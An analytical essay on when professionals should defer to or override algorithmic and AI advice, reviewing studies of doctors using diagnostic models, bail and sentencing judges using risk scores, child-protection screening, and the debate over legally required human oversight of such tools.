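One argument against deferring to medical AI, that writers exaggerate its accuracy, is starting to look outdated for reading images. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed ear disease from images, then saw a model's answer and could change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the model's answer in 395 of these, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected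 it in the other 104, and only 32% of those final diagnoses were correct.

These figures do not quite prove that the doctors should always have switched to the model's answer. The doctors were right in 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected its advice, so the model was wrong in those. In the other 71, the doctors were wrong, but the model may have been wrong too. Always switching would have been better for junior residents if the model was right in more than 8 of the 40 cases they got wrong after rejecting its advice. For professors, the model would have had to be right in more than 11 of 15 such cases. Deferring to the model is therefore a more plausible rule for beginners than for experts.

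The evidence on choosing treatments is less favourable to the models. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether to treat or observe brain aneurysms (weak bulges in arteries) that had not burst. The models' recommendations matched those of a team of specialists in about 72% to 80% of cases. ChatGPT leaned towards treatment however the case was worded. Gemini did so only when the case was written in the third person rather than the patient's voice, a change that should make no medical difference. Claude showed no significant lean.

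As with Watson, though, agreement with doctors is a poor measure of whether advice is right. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (2026) reviews several studies in which cancer teams had good reasons, which nobody had given the model, for rejecting advice that followed the guidelines. These included another illness, earlier side effects and the patient's wishes. Pozzi and colleagues' caution is therefore more persuasive for tasks like PE-TER's than for reading images, mainly because such tasks often have no agreed right answer against which to measure accuracy.

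### Answering to the patient and to a court

Suppose Dr Parker follows PE-TER and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient asks Dr Parker why she gave the drug, but she cannot work out how PE-TER reached its recommendation. Holm (2023) defends the view that doctors need an explanation of the particular output before they may use such advice, against the view that it is enough for the system to have passed established tests of safety and reliability.

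The second seems sufficient in some cases. Doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, and can still answer for the choice by pointing to the trials. Dr Parker could likewise say how PE-TER had performed on similar patients, what information it had and what she checked herself. She would be answering for her decision to rely on PE-TER, which is what the patient can fairly hold her responsible for. But when the advice conflicts with something she can see in this patient, good test results are not enough, and she needs either an explanation or independent evidence.

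*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines English law, under which a doctor is not negligent merely for being wrong. Under *Bolam* (1957), it is generally enough to follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must be logically defensible. Berz concludes that doctors have no general duty to follow a model, even one more accurate than the average doctor, because it may not be better than a particular doctor for a particular patient.

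Berz argues that a duty could arise when three conditions hold. The tool must be lawful to use, it must be endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, and the doctor must be able to understand the recommendation in clinical terms. A doctor who departed from the recommendation would then have to give a reason, and mere unease would not be enough. Dr Parker's reasons would be the patient's earlier bleed, kidney disease and wishes. Following an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable, but not if the doctor ignored clear signs that it was wrong or used it on patients it was not designed for.

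These rules could push doctors towards or away from following a model. Before a tool is officially endorsed, a doctor is safest following usual practice, even if that means ignoring good advice. Afterwards, following the tool is safer, because only departures need a defence. A doctor who overrules a model and turns out to be wrong also leaves a record showing that the model was right. Hospitals might be tempted to keep fewer records, but Berz points out that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. Dr Parker should therefore write down what PE-TER recommended and why she did or did not follow it.

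### Whether clinical judgement should come first

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that clinical judgement should take priority over a model's output. They draw on the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two. The third depends on the patient's values and circumstances, which doctors learn about through conversation. They think this conversation protects dignity because the doctor responds to a particular person and not just to data. Doctors must therefore be free to reject a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the clinical context or their own professional assessment, and software should make rejecting advice as easy as accepting it.

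This is a good argument for Dr Parker's freedom to depart from PE-TER, since she learned of the patient's fear by listening. It is much weaker when the question is factual and the model is clearly more accurate. Suppose a model checks scans for clots and reads 95 out of 100 patients' scans correctly, while a doctor reads 85 correctly. If the doctor always prefers her own reading, ten more patients get the wrong diagnosis. Talking to them would not help, because they do not know whether they have a clot. She can accept the model's reading and still discuss treatment with them.

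Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that failing to use a tool shown to reduce errors is a professional failure unless the doctor can justify it, but that she has no duty to defer to the tool. Yet a doctor who consults a more accurate tool and then always trusts her own reading gains nothing. On factual questions, her "own professional assessment" should prevail only if she can point to evidence the model didn't have or if she has usually been right when she departed from it before. Meehl set the same test for "broken leg" cases, in which a clinician overrides a formula. Counting her past record allows for an experienced doctor's gut feeling, which Pozzi and colleagues rightly don't want to dismiss.

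The appeal to dialogue also supports the patient's authority more clearly than the doctor's. Yet Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not limit the doctor's choice of diagnostic tools, including AI. On their view, the doctor could use a model even if the patient objected. If dialogue matters because it lets patients take part in decisions about their care, that objection deserves more weight, at least when the doctor can do nearly as well without the model.

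## What happens when people override models

A doctor's past record shows whether departing from a model has helped their patients. Researchers have collected similar evidence about judges, child protection workers and doctors as groups, but their findings are easy to misread because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose a parole board makes the right decision in 70% of cases on its own and in 75% when it sees a model's output, while the model alone would be right in 80%. The model has improved the board's decisions, but the board's overrides introduce more errors than they correct. Researchers would therefore report a success if they compared the board's decisions with and without the model, but a failure if they compared the board's decisions using the model with those of the model alone.

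The results also depend on what researchers count as a right decision. Bail studies mostly count missed court dates and new arrests, while the main child protection trial counts hospital visits. None of these measures shows whether a decision was merciful or fair.

### Bail judges

American judges who decide whether to jail people before trial have to predict who would miss court or commit a crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on records of more than 750,000 such decisions in New York City. In simulations, using the algorithm's choices reduced crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

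The New York judges never saw the algorithm, so they were not overriding it, but comparing their decisions with its predictions shows where their own predictions went wrong. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, points out that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to be strict with low-risk people whose charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did. It kept their usual way of weighing the record but left out the variation in their decisions between similar cases, so much of that variation was probably noise.

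Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

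A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them miss court, however well the judge predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, a judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 miss court or commit a new offence. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or reoffended, the judge has chosen worse than the algorithm. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate those outcomes from defendants with similar scores whom other judges had released.

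On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by tossing a coin to decide whom to override.

The better and worse judges used the recorded data in much the same way, but differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points over their next few work periods. These comparisons are only suggestive,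 because only about six of the 62 judges studied were in the better group. Still, they fit Meehl's suspicion that clinicians believe they have spotted a broken leg more often than they have.

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a courtroom had a sample of 1,891. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions made with the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but that the score did not significantly change the rates of wrongly harsh or wrongly lenient decisions. Grimon and Mills (2026) note in *Better Together?* that only one judge took part. An analysis of the same trial found that following the score every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly by being too harsh. So this judge, unlike most of those in the mid-Atlantic city, seems to have been right to override it sometimes.

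A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks this happens because recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. For instance, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can cite that advice if the person commits a crime. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and Albright found that this widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

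### Leniency towards young offenders

In July 2002, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for drug, larceny and fraud offences. The score predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. The state chose a cut-off meant to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk, and recommended probation or a shorter sentence than usual for them.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores, but without any detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), they reported that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it. But fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion based on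 their score received it.

Age explained much of this. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as riskier, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with them because they consider young people less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points and their sentence length by 53%, both relative to older defendants. The actual increases were 4 points and 12%.

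A study that counted only reconvictions would record this leniency as error. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier bail studies made this mistake, because judges may also be reluctant to jail teenagers before trial. Angelova and colleagues can partly answer this concern, because the law in the city they studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and their results were similar for defendants of different ages, races and charges.

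In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because judges exercised their discretion more leniently for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores.

### Child protection workers and college advisers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated, from public records, the risk that a child would be placed in care or reported again. For the riskiest cases, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had entered zeros for some of the data, making some scores wrong.

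De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information shows it is wrong. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the score's introduction. Workers investigated 66% of the reports the system flagged as mandatory, but 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the second.

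These workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the score existed. It was also easier for them to notice that a family's history was missing from a score than it would have been to predict better than a score that included it. They still investigated 57% of the families who should not have been flagged, which is high given that they investigated about 45% of reports overall.

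Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions in the same county. If decisions had followed the score alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for factors the score could not include. The study does not show which children were safer. The smaller gap is an improvement if the score reflected poverty or past surveillance rather than danger, but it could also mean that workers missed some children who needed help.

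Grimon and Mills measured harm to children directly in a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for a random half of households they could see a score predicting whether the child would be removed from home within two years. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the score. Injury admissions were 21% lower for these children, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Access to the score had no detectable effect on new reports or removals.

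Surprisingly, the teams did not follow the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the scores. But they chose different children. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries more often among those they did visit. The score summarised a family's history and left out the current allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score focused more on what had changed and on who else lived in the home. The benefit came mostly in cases where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion was long.

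The trial provides stronger evidence that the score helped the teams than that the teams did better than the algorithm. Letting the score decide alone would have been unlawful, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that any child the rule left out would have been no worse off, which favours the algorithm. Under realistic assumptions the teams did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule was also a weak comparison because it did not use any information from the current call.

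The trial of college advising at Georgia State University is similar. Schechtman and colleagues report that students in the programme had grades 0.16 points higher on average after four years, and a graduation rate 7% higher after six. But of the eleven institutions that ran the trial, only Georgia State had significant benefits. The researchers did not have the original risk predictions, so they could not tell how often advisers disagreed with an alert, or whether the adviser or the alert turned out to be right.

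### Doctors

Radiologists often fail to benefit from good predictions. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their decisions on average, although giving them the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, even though both came from the same image. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60% while the AI puts it at 70%. Combining these estimates as independent evidence gives about 78%. That is too high if both are based on the same shadow on the scan, because the second estimate then adds little information.

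Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless doctors can learn to avoid these errors, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have them work together. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening tested another way to divide the work. The AI sorted mammograms by risk, so that most needed one radiologist instead of the usual two, and also marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists' disagreements with it helped.

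Language models have helped doctors with some decisions and misled them in others. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those using GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those using ordinary references, but no better than GPT-4 did alone. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with a language model's advice available. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85%, while those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73%. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, which raises the average benefit of following them. It may also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch, since doctors who have seen many good answers have less reason to check the next one.

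Doctors who rely on a model may also lose the skill they need to correct it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. But if the effect is real, a trial that lasts a few months will overstate how well doctors can supervise a system they have used for years. The same worry applies to the hotline workers in Allegheny County, because De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired after the score was introduced would notice its errors.

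### Why some people improve on a model

The widest comparison so far is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The experiments predate today's models, which are better than people at many more tasks, so cases where the combination does worse than the AI alone have probably become more common. The newer review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covers only criminal justice and finds modest effects at most.

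Private information explains part of the pattern. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had said, and they knew that the score did not include it. Grimon and Mills argue that this made it easier to judge when to depart from the score. An agency might therefore do better by telling reviewers exactly what information a model lacks than by giving the model every available fact. This would not help where the reviewers' extra information is mostly misleading. Extra facts such as an out-of-state address made the weaker bail judges' predictions worse.

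If a judge's overrides vary with the previous case, averaging the views of several judges would cancel much of that noise, but it would not correct a bias that most of them share, such as overrating the same address. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test hired worse employees. They also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. A high rate of overrides therefore doesn't show whether overriding helps or harms until someone has checked the results.

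The time people have also affects whether they override a model. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. The Colorado teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of their cases. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is too little time for most people to find a model's mistake.

### Telling mercy from a mistake

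Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old with a risk score of 40%, and the 19-year-old reoffends. Court records don't show whether the judge underestimated the risk or knew about it and chose to be lenient. To find out, researchers would need the judge's own forecast, recorded before the outcome. If the judge forecast 40% for each of 100 such releases and 40 people reoffended, the forecasts were accurate and the judge accepted a higher risk for young defendants. If the forecasts were 15% instead, the judge underestimated the risk, even if leniency also played a part.

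Judges who treat something as a reason for leniency should apply it to everyone it fits. Researchers can check this by comparing people who have the same risk score and the same reason for leniency, such as young Black and young white defendants. If judges are lenient mainly with the white defendants, youth is at best part of their reason. Asking judges to record their reasons when they decide would make the check easier, though they may write down the reason that sounds best.

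Claims about fairness usually lack data on the people whom officials left alone. To find out whether the smaller racial gap in Allegheny County left Black children in danger, researchers could compare later injuries among Black and white children whose reports nobody investigated. Hospital records would be better for this than new hotline reports, which partly reflect who is being watched.

Such data would show how much harm mercy causes, but not whether that harm is acceptable. If leniency to 100 young defendants leads to five more burglaries, a judge who calls the decision merciful still owes the victims a justification. With the data, researchers could tell merciful decisions from bad forecasts instead of counting them all as errors, and judges could no longer defend a bad forecast as mercy.

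### Oversight that protects a bad system

Ben Green argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they commonly relied on people to catch an algorithm's errors, although most of the evidence suggested that people could not do so reliably. Green had seen this problem in an earlier experiment with Yiling Chen, in which people with an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it but less accurately than the algorithm alone. He argued that requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt tools that would be unacceptable without it and lets their leaders blame the human reviewer when a tool fails.

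The harm this does depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose staff working alone would wrongly refuse 250 benefit claims a year, while a tool would wrongly refuse 400, of which a reviewer would catch 40. If the agency would have bought the tool even without a reviewer, the reviewer prevents 40 wrongful refusals a year. But if legislators approved the tool only because they were promised a reviewer, that promise has led to 110 more wrongful refusals a year than staff would have made alone.

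Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review. Critics could cite the hotline workers, who did catch faulty scores, as evidence that Green is too pessimistic about people. But those workers had the records, the training and the freedom to disagree, which a law that merely requires a human reviewer does not guarantee. Their success is a reason to test oversight, as Green proposes, rather than assume it works.

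A better reply is that reviewers do more than correct predictions. They can hear a claimant's side, show mercy and take responsibility, and an accuracy test would not measure any of this. But a reviewer who approves everything does none of these things, so an agency that defends review on these grounds should still have to show that reviewers sometimes change a result for the reasons it gives. Demanding too much proof is also dangerous. If an agency responds to weak evidence for oversight by removing the reviewers and keeping the tool, the people it wrongly refuses are worse off, so Green's test has to apply to the tool as well as to the reviewer.

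Agencies could run part of that test cheaply. The wrong scores in Allegheny County were accidental, but an agency could insert a few deliberately, count how many its reviewers catch, and correct the rest before any decision takes effect. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Repeating the test each year would also show whether reviewers were getting worse at noticing errors.
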